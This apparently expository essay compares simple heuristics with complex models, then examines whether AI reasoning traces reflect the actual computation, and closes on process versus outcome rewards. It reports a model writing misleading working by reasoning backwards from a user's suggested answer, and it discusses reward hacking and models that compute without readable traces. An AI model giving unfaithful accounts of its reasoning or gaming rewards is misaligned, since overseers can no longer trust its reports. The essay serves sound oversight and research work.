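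One claim for simple rules in a changing world comes from flu prediction. Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) compared it with a rule that assumes the latest known share still holds. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) cites this work as a case in which a simple procedure predicted disease better than a complex one.

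A plausible reason is that people search for flu when it is in the news as well as when they are ill, so the link between searches and illness can change. The latest count reflects the new situation after a short delay. But the one-point rule cannot predict a sudden rise, and a model that combined the latest count with searches might beat both.

### How much the tests prove

Regression is a rather weak competitor because it assumes that the effects of the cues simply add up, so a rule that beats it may still lose to other formal methods. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) compared take-the-best with four stronger methods on the German cities: a small neural network, a decision tree and two methods that compare each new case with stored examples. Take-the-best was ahead when the methods had seen few of the comparisons and almost level when they had seen most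 of them. The scoring probably favoured the other methods, because it covered all 6,806 comparisons, including those used in training, and a method that stores examples can score well on those by retrieving them. Gigerenzer also cites later tests in which take-the-best matched or beat more modern methods, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

Simple rules do have an advantage over formal methods, but mostly when samples are small. Defenders of heuristics can accept that limit, because small samples are common and waiting for more data doesn't always help. An investor with 3,000 months of share prices would have records going back 250 years, to an economy very different from today's.

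Knowing in advance which rule to use is harder. Take-the-best looks quick because someone has already estimated the validity of every cue and ranked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this hidden work. It also reports that no simple linear rule does well on all the common test data sets, although almost every data set has some simple rule that does well on it. An overseer who responds by trying twenty simple rules on the same 50 cases and keeping the best one is fitting noise, which simple rules are supposed to prevent.

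People can learn which rule fits if they get feedback. Rieskamp and Otto (2002) asked participants to act as bank consultants and use six cues to say which of two companies was more creditworthy. Once feedback began, participants' choices matched take-the-best more often if take-the-best was usually right, and less often if a weighted sum was usually right. But an overseer of forecasts for 2050 has no such feedback to learn from.

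Another objection is that heuristics don't really compete with Bayesian methods, because they are Bayesian methods with extreme assumptions. A prior is what a Bayesian assumes before seeing the data. In a simple model, the estimated weight of a cue is

(n × weight in the data + k × prior weight) / (n + k)

where n is the number of cases and k is the strength of the prior. Suppose that ten cases suggest a weight of 3 and the prior weight is 1. The estimate is 3 if k is 0 and 2 if k is 10, and it approaches 1 as k grows without limit. If every cue has a weight of 1, the model simply counts cues, which is tallying.

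This view explains why tallying works when data are scarce, but it also raises the question of why anyone should ignore the extra information entirely when they could give it a small weight. In the clinic example with little data, if the clinic gives the formal forecast a weight of one quarter and the simple forecast three quarters, the combined forecast averages 21.75 and the squared bias is about 3.1. If the two methods' sampling errors are independent, the variance is 9/16 + 9/16, or about 1.1. Adding the noise of 4 gives a total error of about 8.2, which is lower than the simple rule's 9.

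Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, reply that the Bayesian analysis covers only a few basic heuristics and simple problems, and assumes that someone knows the possible states and outcomes. This is a fair defence of heuristics for open-ended problems, but it does less to defend the classic tests of take-the-best, which used simple problems of this kind.

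The bias-variance equation applies to squared error, but take-the-best answers questions where each answer is either right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the equation breaks down for that kind of scoring. Variance can even help. For example, a biased rule might pick the wrong one of two cities whatever sample it learned from. A method whose choice varies with the sample, and is right after 40 percent of samples, would do better. This weakens the usual explanation of why take-the-best does well, but it doesn't affect the results, because Czerlinski and colleagues counted right answers directly.

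### Whether inconsistency costs anything

Critics of heuristics often treat inconsistency as irrational in itself. The standard argument for this is the money pump. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap any item for one he prefers. If he starts with A, he pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, so he has A again but is £3 poorer.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that inconsistent preferences harm people. They found more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences, but no case of anyone becoming a money pump. Of the more than 1,000 articles they found on preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how someone asks, only four had tested whether the reversals did any harm. The reversals largely disappeared once people got financial feedback or were exploited. Gigerenzer concludes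 that there is little evidence that inconsistency harms people, but warns that this doesn't prove it is harmless.

The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion, because four articles out of a thousand is very little evidence either way. Also, if people stop being inconsistent when it starts to cost them money, then inconsistency can be costly.

Evidence on whether consistent people hold more accurate beliefs is also mixed. Berg and colleagues (2016) asked 133 economists about screening for prostate cancer. Those who gave consistent probabilities did not hold more true beliefs than the others, and the most consistent economist held the most false ones. But among the AI forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones were generally more accurate. Both results can be right, since inconsistency may be a sign of poor forecasting in one group and not in another.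 An overseer has to check whether it is such a sign in the system at hand.

Defenders of heuristics can't give up consistency altogether, because take-the-best relies on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, the rule needs a ranking of cues. If rent control were more valid than vacant homes, vacant homes more valid than climate, and climate more valid than rent control, no cue would rank first for the rule to check. It is reasonable to require that a procedure be consistent enough to run, and to require more consistency only if there is evidence that it improves the answers.

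### Models trained on vast data

A language model learns from far more text than any person could read, so the argument for using simple rules when samples are small is much weaker for questions that its training data cover well. The best AI forecasters also tied with the professionals in Metaculus tournaments, which counts against any general claim that complex models do badly under uncertainty. But those tournaments didn't compare the AI systems with simple heuristics, and a language model may use a simple rule, such as starting from how often similar events have happened before.

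Data can still be scarce for the question at hand. A model trained on millions of recipes may have almost no data on what one family eats. Fu and Sridharan studied this problem with an AI agent that helps people in a simulated home. When a user asks it to put a fruit on the table, and there are apples, oranges and bananas, the agent has to work out which one the user means. It describes objects by simple attributes, such as juiciness, and learns each user's preferences from a short history. If someone often eats oranges in the afternoon and there are none left, the agent can offer an apple instead of chips. It combines three simple scores: how well an object fits the request, how prominent it has been in the session, and how well it fits that user's habits. The agent asks the user if these scores don't settle which object to choose.

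Their system consistently did better than methods based on language models. This is good evidence that built-in structure helps when there are few examples of a user's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that ignoring information helps, because the system also includes logical reasoning, attributes that people have checked, and a language model, GPT-5.1. In Bayesian terms, the designers gave it a strong prior that happened to suit the task. They tested it in simulation, and newer models may need less built-in structure.

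A network can also learn such assumptions from its training. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues asked a language model to invent thousands of realistic tasks, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. In about 75 percent of the roughly 10,000 tasks that related one quantity to another, the relationship was a straight line, usually sloping upward. The researchers then trained a neural network on the tasks. Like people, it became better at learning rising lines than falling ones, with an average squared error of 0.53 for rising lines and 0.93 for falling ones.

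Across 15 experiments on how people learn and decide, the network predicted people's choices better than several established psychological models. Jagadish and colleagues measured how closely the network resembled people, so the result doesn't show that it was more accurate than a formal method. But the network's preference for rising lines works like a heuristic that helps when most relationships rise and would cause errors in a job where most of them fall. A trained model's ecological rationality therefore depends on how well its training tasks match the tasks it meets in use, and distribution shift can turn a useful assumption into a source of error.

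Fabi and Hagendorff made a similar, tentative prediction in 2022, before today's language models existed. They suggested that human-like biases would help little when a machine has plenty of computing power and a stable, well-defined task, but might help when data are scarce or conditions change quickly. The work on the household agent fits this prediction.

### What an overseer can check

Suppose the hospital is choosing between its two-symptom rule and an AI system that reads the whole record. The hospital can start by checking how much relevant data there is. It should then fit the statistical model or adapt the AI system on 100 cases, then 200, 400 and 800, and test each version on the same separate set of patients. If accuracy is still rising at 800 cases, more data may reverse a result that currently favours the rule. If accuracy levelled off at 200, collecting more data of the same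 kind won't help much.

To test stability, the hospital should fit each method on data from earlier years and test it on the most recent year. A random split would hide any change over time because it puts old and recent patients in both halves. A simple rule isn't always safer when conditions change, because it may rely on a single cue. If staff start to record that cue differently, or patients learn which symptom gets them seen first, the rule can fail immediately, while a method with many cues can still use the others.

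The hospital can count how often the rule and the more complex method agree. If they agree on 90 of 100 patients, their accuracy can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and staff can concentrate on the 10 disagreements. A rule that stops at the best cue loses no accuracy compared with a weighted sum if that cue outweighs all the others combined. But if several weaker cues together often outweigh the best one, the rule will miss patients whose danger shows only in the combination.

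The last check is to audit outcomes on new cases after the hospital has stopped adjusting the rule and the AI system. The score should weight each mistake by its harm, since sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Including at least one very simple rule is worthwhile, even if nobody plans to use it. If an expensive AI system can't beat a two-symptom rule on new patients, the hospital can use the rule, and its staff can check every decision by hand.

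## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Suppose the hospital chooses the AI system over its two-symptom rule. For one patient, the system recommends admission and writes that it weighed the fever, the blood pressure, the scan and the medical history. Every step is valid, but the system may have based its answer on a single symptom and might have recommended admission whatever the scan showed. A step audit can't detect this because it covers only the text, not the computation behind the answer.

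The audit can still establish that the hospital should admit this patient, because a sound argument supports its conclusion however the system reached it. But the audit may reveal little about the system. A hundred sound traces are good evidence that the system will cope with a patient whose scan and symptoms conflict if the traces produce its answers, but almost no evidence of this if a single symptom produces them.

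An invalid trace can also be faithful. In the pen calculation with two slips that cancel, the faulty working did produce the answer of £8. So finding invalid traces in an experiment doesn't necessarily mean they are unfaithful.

### How models add

Researchers can sometimes study the computation directly by tracing which parts of a network respond to which inputs, then switching parts off to see what changes. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the total and the other works out its last digit. A total between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

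Other researchers have found even more fragmented methods. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarizes work describing a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons apply simple rules. One neuron might respond whenever the result is divisible by 5. No single rule computes the sum, but together the rules usually produce the right answer.

The difference between the method a model describes and the one it uses matters when its actual method fails on sums the school method would get right. Models write numbers from left to right, but carries move from right to left. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models handle this by looking one digit ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, a model has to know whether the tens will carry. Looking one digit ahead, it finds 4 + 5 = 9, which doesn't carry. But the units add to 12, and their carry turns the 9 into a 10, so the first digit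 should be 4, not 3.

In random sums, the tens digits add up to exactly 9 only one time in ten, so this shortcut would do well on a random test. An overseer who knew about the shortcut could test sums like 147 + 255, but one who believed the model's description of the school method would have no reason to worry about them.

An internal method that differs from the model's written description isn't necessarily bad. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral. They propose that the models add by combining positions on it, much as people add hours on a clock face. This procedure is orderly, though it differs from the addition taught in schools.

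These accounts of addition differ, and researchers haven't yet combined them, partly because several internal mechanisms can fit the same evidence. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) explains models' comparisons by a weighted mix of cues. When a model compares 900 grams with 2 kilograms, for example, the larger number favours the first quantity and the larger unit favours the second. But according to the paper, its methods don't uniquely identify how the models make the comparison.

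In the 36 + 59 example, the model explained itself after answering. Anthropic's researchers also found a case where misleading reasoning came before the answer. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for help with a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote down 0.8 as if it had. The true value is about 0.76. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's answer, which the model had divided by 5.

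When researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written working changed to arrive at the new one. But when the problem needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it got the right answer whatever the user suggested. Written reasoning can therefore be faithful on one question and unfaithful on the next. The researchers chose these questions because they expected this behaviour, and their method captures only part of what the network does. The examples show that a model can work backwards from a suggested answer, but not how often it does.

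*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether training can teach models to describe what happens inside them, and whether a model can explain itself better than other models can explain it.

### School mathematics that a program can check

Studying a network from the inside is slow, so some researchers train small models on problems where a program can check every step. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used models with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. They trained them on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems. One problem, reworded, is:

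> Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs are there in a salt marsh?

The walruses don't affect the answer. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees. Each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, or 39 organs. All arithmetic in iGSM starts again from 0 after 22, so 39 becomes 16. The answer is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

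The program that generates a problem also records which quantities each step needs. A second program can then check four things in a model's trace:

- Every name that a step uses has an earlier definition.
- Every step uses the right quantities.
- The arithmetic is correct.
- The trace ends with the quantity that the question asks for.

Unlike the language model judges used for IneqMath, this checker is an ordinary program that applies the same rules every time. Its one gap is that it doesn't check how a step combines its quantities, so a few traces pass but still end in a wrong answer.

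The researchers trained the main model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, 750 of the 2,376 right answers came with an invalid trace. The checker attributed none of these to an arithmetic error, so redoing the sums would have been a poor way to find them. About half failed only when the checker compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. An overseer who audited this model only on familiar problems would have found almost no invalid traces behind right answers, and would have badly underestimated how common they were on longer problems.

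The answers mostly came out right by luck. In 377 of the 750 traces, the first error was a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the error did not change the value, often because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such luck is common in iGSM, where every number is between 0 and 22 and about 15 percent of the answers are 0. The 31.6 percent figure would probably be lower for problems with larger and more varied numbers.

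These traces could also be faithful, because a model that reads a 0 from the wrong line and carries on from there is still using its trace. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure faithfulness. Their result shows that a right answer becomes weaker evidence of valid steps as problems grow longer than those in training.

### Training on the wrong traces

Puduppully and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by changing the traces in the training data. They trained some models on traces taken from other problems, each paired with the right answer to the actual problem. In one test problem, a shark has as many of one type of bone as a bass has of another, which is 11. A model trained this way wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, each with a result of 0, and then answered 11.

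The researchers trained other models on traces in which they had shuffled together the tokens of the first few sentences and left the rest unchanged. They trained still others to answer without a trace.

| Training traces | Right on familiar problems (1 to 15 operations) | Right at 15 operations | Right at 20 | Right at 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
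| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Only the models trained on correct traces wrote any valid ones, but the model trained on traces from other problems still got 82 percent of familiar problems right. This average is high because most familiar problems are short. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 37 percent of those with ten and 20 percent of those with fifteen. On longer problems it scored 16 to 17 percent, compared with about 15 percent for always answering 0.

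The traces from other problems were useless, since the model with no trace did slightly better. So both models solved the short problems inside the network. An overseer who saw a correct trace next to a right answer to such a problem couldn't assume that the model had needed the trace.

On problems with 20 operations, though, the model with correct traces scored 83 percent and the model with no trace scored 18 percent. Problems this long need more computation than one pass through the network allows. A trace is therefore more likely to have contributed to an answer if the model couldn't have reached that answer without it.

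The lightly shuffled traces show that a trace can contribute to the answer even when it is unreadable and no auditor could approve it. The model trained on them matched the model trained on correct traces at every length, apart from small differences that are within the variation between training runs. The traces' opening sentences were jumbled but still contained names and values, and the later sentences were intact.

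Some of the tidiness in a model's trace may also come from how its training questions were set, rather than from planning. Models trained on correct traces almost always compute only the quantities they need, but every training question had asked about the last quantity in a chain. When the researchers kept the text and asked about an earlier quantity, the share of right answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent at 20 operations. In a version with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 percent. These rates are still low, but most of the extra steps were ones that the original question would have needed.

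### Mazes

An earlier experiment gave a more surprising result. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that works as follows:

1. Start with a list that contains only the starting cell.
2. Give each cell on the list a score, which is the number of steps taken to reach it plus an estimate of the distance left. The estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls.
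3. Take the cell with the lowest score off the list, and add its open neighbours.
4. Repeat until the cell taken off the list is the goal, then read off the path that led there.

A cell that is 3 steps from the start and at least 5 from the goal scores 8, the sum of the two numbers. Each line of the trace records that the algorithm added or removed a cell and gives the two parts of that cell's score. A checking program can replay the lines and reject a trace that, for example, enters a wall or removes a cell that was never on the list.

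The researchers trained one model on mazes without loops and another on mazes with randomly placed walls. The first found a correct path in 80 percent of new mazes of the same kind, and 98 percent of those paths came with a valid trace. The second found a correct path in 56 percent of its new mazes, and 81 percent of those came with a valid trace. Correct paths also became weaker evidence of valid traces in a separate test of longer searches, where the share with a valid trace fell from 88 percent for searches of familiar length to 52 percent for the longest.

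Models trained on traces from other mazes never produced a valid trace, but they found paths at least as often as models trained on correct traces. On mazes without loops, they found 83 percent of paths, compared with 80 percent for models trained on correct traces and 10 percent for models trained without traces. On mazes with random walls, they found 89 percent, compared with 56 percent for models trained on correct traces.

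Traces from other problems therefore helped with mazes but not with school mathematics. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because a harder iGSM problem needs a longer chain of steps, each of which depends on the last, while a new type of maze has a different layout on a grid of the same size. This fits their results on long problems, but it doesn't explain why an irrelevant trace is so much better than none in a maze. Writing any trace may help by giving the network more passes in which to compute, whatever the words mean.

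A model could hardly find 83 percent of paths by luck, so the network must have done some effective computation. The invalid traces show only that this computation wasn't the search written in them. It could be a different, sound method or a collection of shortcuts that work on these mazes.

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further by rewarding them only for correct paths. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56 to 89 percent, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 percent. For mazes without loops, accuracy rose by 10 points and the traces stayed almost entirely valid. Rewarding only results can make traces less valid, but it doesn't always.

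Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't rely on traces to monitor systems in safety-critical work, and should have a third party verify the outputs instead. This is good advice when the output can be verified, as a path through a maze can. But small models with a vocabulary of only 944 symbols are a weak basis for a general rule about systems that learned from human writing. The researchers did get broadly similar results when they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the same task, which strengthens the maze result but doesn't show that it holds for other kinds of work.

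### Cutting the trace short

Most traces are in ordinary language, which no program can check in this way. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that work on such traces.

Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers keep only the first k tokens of the trace and make the model answer immediately. They record pₖ, the probability that the model now gives its original answer, and compare it with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens. The score is the average difference over all the places where they could cut:

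causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), for k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a model asked about the four pens gives £8 a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything, and the probability stays at 0.9 throughout the trace. Every term is 0, so the score is 0, and the trace made no difference to the answer. Suppose instead that the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and rises to 0.9 once the model has written 4 × 3 = 12. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is about 0.53. It applies to half of the cuts, so the score is about 0.27.

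Sufficiency measures whether the trace contains enough for someone else to work out the answer:

1. Delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace.
2. Give a second model the question and the trace, and ask for the answer.
3. Give the second model the trace alone, and ask again.
4. Score 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

A trace that reads "multiply the price by the number of pens, then subtract" would probably score 0, because nobody could get £8 from it without the question. The measure is lenient. A trace can score 1 with steps missing, or because the second model makes the same mistake twice. It can also score 1 just by repeating the question, so the researchers made a stricter version that removes the repetition.

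The two scores can differ. If a model writes a clear explanation after it has settled on an answer, the explanation is sufficient but has no causal importance. Private shorthand that the model relies on can be causally important without being sufficient.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 reasoning tasks and rewarded only its final answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a task about rearranging grids of numbers, the model got more answers right while its traces shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate grids.

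The best evidence that these traces did little comes from a second copy of the model, which the researchers trained to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model with reasoning finished about 5 percentage points less accurate than the model without it. On tasks where either score was high, the model with reasoning finished 18 points ahead. So the scores seem to separate the tasks where reasoning helped from those where it contributed little to the answer.

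A change in training can raise low scores. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to 0, the researchers first trained the model on 64 traces from a stronger model and then rewarded its answers as before. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy also improved.

### Changing what the trace contains

A high score for causal importance doesn't prove that a trace is faithful, because cutting a trace removes computing time as well as content. The maze models that wrote out searches of other mazes might score well if they needed to write several thousand tokens before they could find the path. A stricter test keeps the trace and changes one of its steps.

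Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, ran such a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained several versions to solve equations such as

−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122

One version of the model wrote out the current equation after every operation. After subtracting 10 from both sides, for example, it wrote −4(2x + 13) = −132. Another listed the operations without writing any intermediate equations. The researchers then replaced an intermediate equation with one from a different problem. Versions that frequently wrote equations usually went on to solve the new equation correctly, so they were working from the written equation. Versions that wrote equations less frequently were less likely to solve the new one.

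The version that wrote every equation got 97 percent of answers right, and none of its right answers came from wrong steps. The version that wrote none got 59 percent right, barely more than the 56 percent for a version trained to answer without reasoning, and 16.6 percent of its right answers came with wrong steps. This suggests that overseers should require intermediate results, not only a list of what the system did. Auditors can check these results more easily, and the model in this experiment also relied on them more. However, the models had learned this format in training, and asking an existing model to use it may not have the same effect.

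A model that relies on its trace can also be thrown off by errors in it. In another test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. A model that works step by step has to detect and undo the change. When 30 percent of operations were replaced, the version that wrote every equation got 190 answers right and the version that wrote none got 428. A system with faithful traces may therefore be more fragile than one that ignores its traces when something goes wrong partway through.

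### Testing a system in use

Small models make these experiments possible because researchers can control everything the models learn, but they are a poor guide to how often the largest models write unfaithful traces. Evidence from long problems suggests that large models should also depend on their traces when a task is too hard to do in one pass. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the leading models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to improvements in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, so the ability is likely to grow as models improve.

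An overseer therefore has to test the system at hand, on tasks like those it will do. A simple first test is to turn reasoning off, if the developer allows it, and compare accuracy with and without it. If the hospital's system is equally accurate without a trace, the trace probably contributes little to its answers. If accuracy falls sharply, the trace helps in some way, though the maze experiment shows that its content may be irrelevant.

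Many overseers can't see the full trace, let alone cut or edit it, but they can change the input. The hospital could take records where the trace gives the scan as the main reason for admission, replace each scan with a normal one, and run the system again. If it still recommends admission in most cases, the scan probably wasn't the main reason.

The hospital could also add something that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a senior doctor already favours admission. It should run the test several times with and without the note, because answers can vary by chance. If the note changes the recommendation and the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out a cause of the answer, as it did when Claude worked backwards from the user's 4. If the hospital sees only a summary of the trace, it can't tell whether the trace itself left out the note.

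## Deciding whether to reward valid steps in training

An overseer who finds invalid steps in a system's traces might ask the developer to reward valid steps in training. But an overseer can have good reasons to require valid steps in finished answers without wanting the developer to reward them in training.

A checker's mistakes do more harm in training than in an audit. Suppose a checker never notices when a model draws a general conclusion from a single case, and 1 in 100 of the model's solutions contains this error. In an audit, the overseer wrongly accepts about 1 solution in 100. In training, those solutions get full marks, so the model makes the error more often, especially on problems where a valid argument is hard to find. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score well without doing the task well.

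But training that ignores the steps can also make them less valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded one of their maze models only for correct paths, the model found more correct paths, but fewer of them came with a valid trace.

### Experiments with step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics problems. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and built two reward models, which are models that score solutions:

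- The outcome-trained reward model learned from labels that showed only whether each final answer was right.
- The step-trained reward model learned from people, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. This gave 9,856 step labels.

The language model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. People then checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each version.

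| Training | How the researchers picked a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from the outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
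| Imitation, then reward from the outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from the step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When training rewarded only right answers, 12.4 percent of the model's right answers came from reasoning with wrong steps, compared with 3.8 percent for the version with the most supervision of its steps. The paper's headline result, a fall in this rate from 14.0 to 3.4 percent, doesn't compare outcome supervision with process supervision. The 14.0 percent comes from an earlier and larger model, and the reward model used to reach 3.4 percent learned only from final answers.

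The table also gives no sign that training on step scores made the steps more valid than using the scores only to choose among finished solutions. For the model that imitated human solutions, choosing with the step-trained reward model cut the rate of wrong steps from 11.4 to 3.5 percent. When the model was also trained on that reward model's scores, the rate was 3.8 percent, though wrong answers fell slightly. These measurements are noisy because the people who checked the steps often disagreed. The 3.8 percent would be 0.5 percent if a mistake counted only when both checkers saw it, and 7.1 percent if one was enough.

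Surprisingly, the outcome-trained reward model's scores agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. This is probably because a wrong step in these problems usually leads to a wrong answer, so detecting wrong steps is a good way to predict outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. If the validity of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right, a model that judges outcomes accurately must pick up information about the steps.

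Outcome labels are a poor guide to which steps are valid when flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer, and this happens often. In the iGSM problems, multiplying by zero could hide an earlier mistake. On true-or-false questions, a worthless argument has about an even chance of reaching the right answer.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected many more step labels, 800,000 across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A step got a positive label if it was correct and reasonable. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that process supervision did better than outcome supervision "even when judged by outcomes". Here too, the reward models chose among finished solutions, so the result mainly supports using step labels to judge answers.

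Labels like these are expensive, and researchers have looked for cheaper ones. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods. One of them, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is valid, the same weakness Pandit and colleagues saw in trained step scorers. *LeanPRM* takes step labels from the proof assistant Lean and uses them to train a checker that reads ordinary language. These labels have a firmer basis than labels from another model, but the checker is a learned model and can still be wrong.

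### The move to outcome rewards

DeepSeek-R1 made outcome rewards prominent in 2025. Its developers avoided using neural networks as graders because a model can learn to exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise says that a rule that checks final answers is hard to exploit if the rule is trustworthy, while a learned step scorer can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking.

One drawback of outcome rewards is that they carry little information. DeepSeek's method compares each response's reward with its group's average, so if all sixteen responses to a hard question are in the right format but have wrong answers, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A step reward could still favour a response that went wrong only in its last line.

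### How much a model can learn from outcomes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how many more examples a learner needs if it has only outcome labels. Their main theorem covers a learner with a fixed collection of n past attempts at a task. Each attempt has H steps, and H is called the horizon. At every step the system is in a state s, such as a position on a chessboard, and takes an action a, which earns a reward r(s, a). With process supervision, the data include the reward for every step. With outcome supervision, they include only the total:

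R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

The learner can estimate the missing step rewards by finding the reward function that best fits the totals. Suppose the first step is A or B, and the second is C or D. In the data, A then C earns 2 points, A then D earns 1, and B then C earns 1. Choosing C instead of D is therefore worth 1 point, and so is choosing A instead of B. So B then D should earn 0, although it does not appear in the data.

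The theorem says how accurate such estimates are. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. For any policy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here J(π) is the average total reward that the policy really earns, Ĵ(π) is the average according to the estimated step rewards, and M is the number of reward functions that the learner considers. The symbol ≲ means "at most a constant times". C measures how well the data cover what the policy does:

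C = the largest value of (how often π reaches s and takes a) / (how often the data do)

To keep the error below ε, the learner needs a number of attempts proportional to H³ × C × log(M/δ) / ε². Once it has the step rewards, it can use any method designed for process supervision. So outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". The learner may need more attempts than it would with step labels, but only by a factor that grows like a fixed power of H. Going from 20 steps to 40 would double a factor of H, but would multiply a factor of 2^H by about a million. "Statistically" refers to the number of attempts, and the theorem doesn't cover how much computing the method takes.

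In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated more exactly how many extra attempts are needed when a total reward replaces step rewards. In the worst case, the number is multiplied by H, the number of steps, so a task with 20 steps could need about 20 times as many attempts.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is useful only if C is small, which means that each state and action the policy uses must be reasonably common in the data, though a complete sequence of them can be rare. For example, if each attempt consists of 20 random choices between two options, and earlier choices don't affect the state, each option appears in half of the attempts at each step. C is then 2, even though any particular sequence of 20 choices appears only about once in a million attempts.

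This advantage largely disappears for a language model that writes one token at a time, because its state is the whole text so far. Choosing D after A and choosing D after B are then actions in different states, so the attempts that began with A no longer guarantee anything about B then D. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts here, which can grow exponentially with length. The theorem is therefore much weaker for reasoning traces than for tasks such as controlling a robot, where different histories can lead to the same state.

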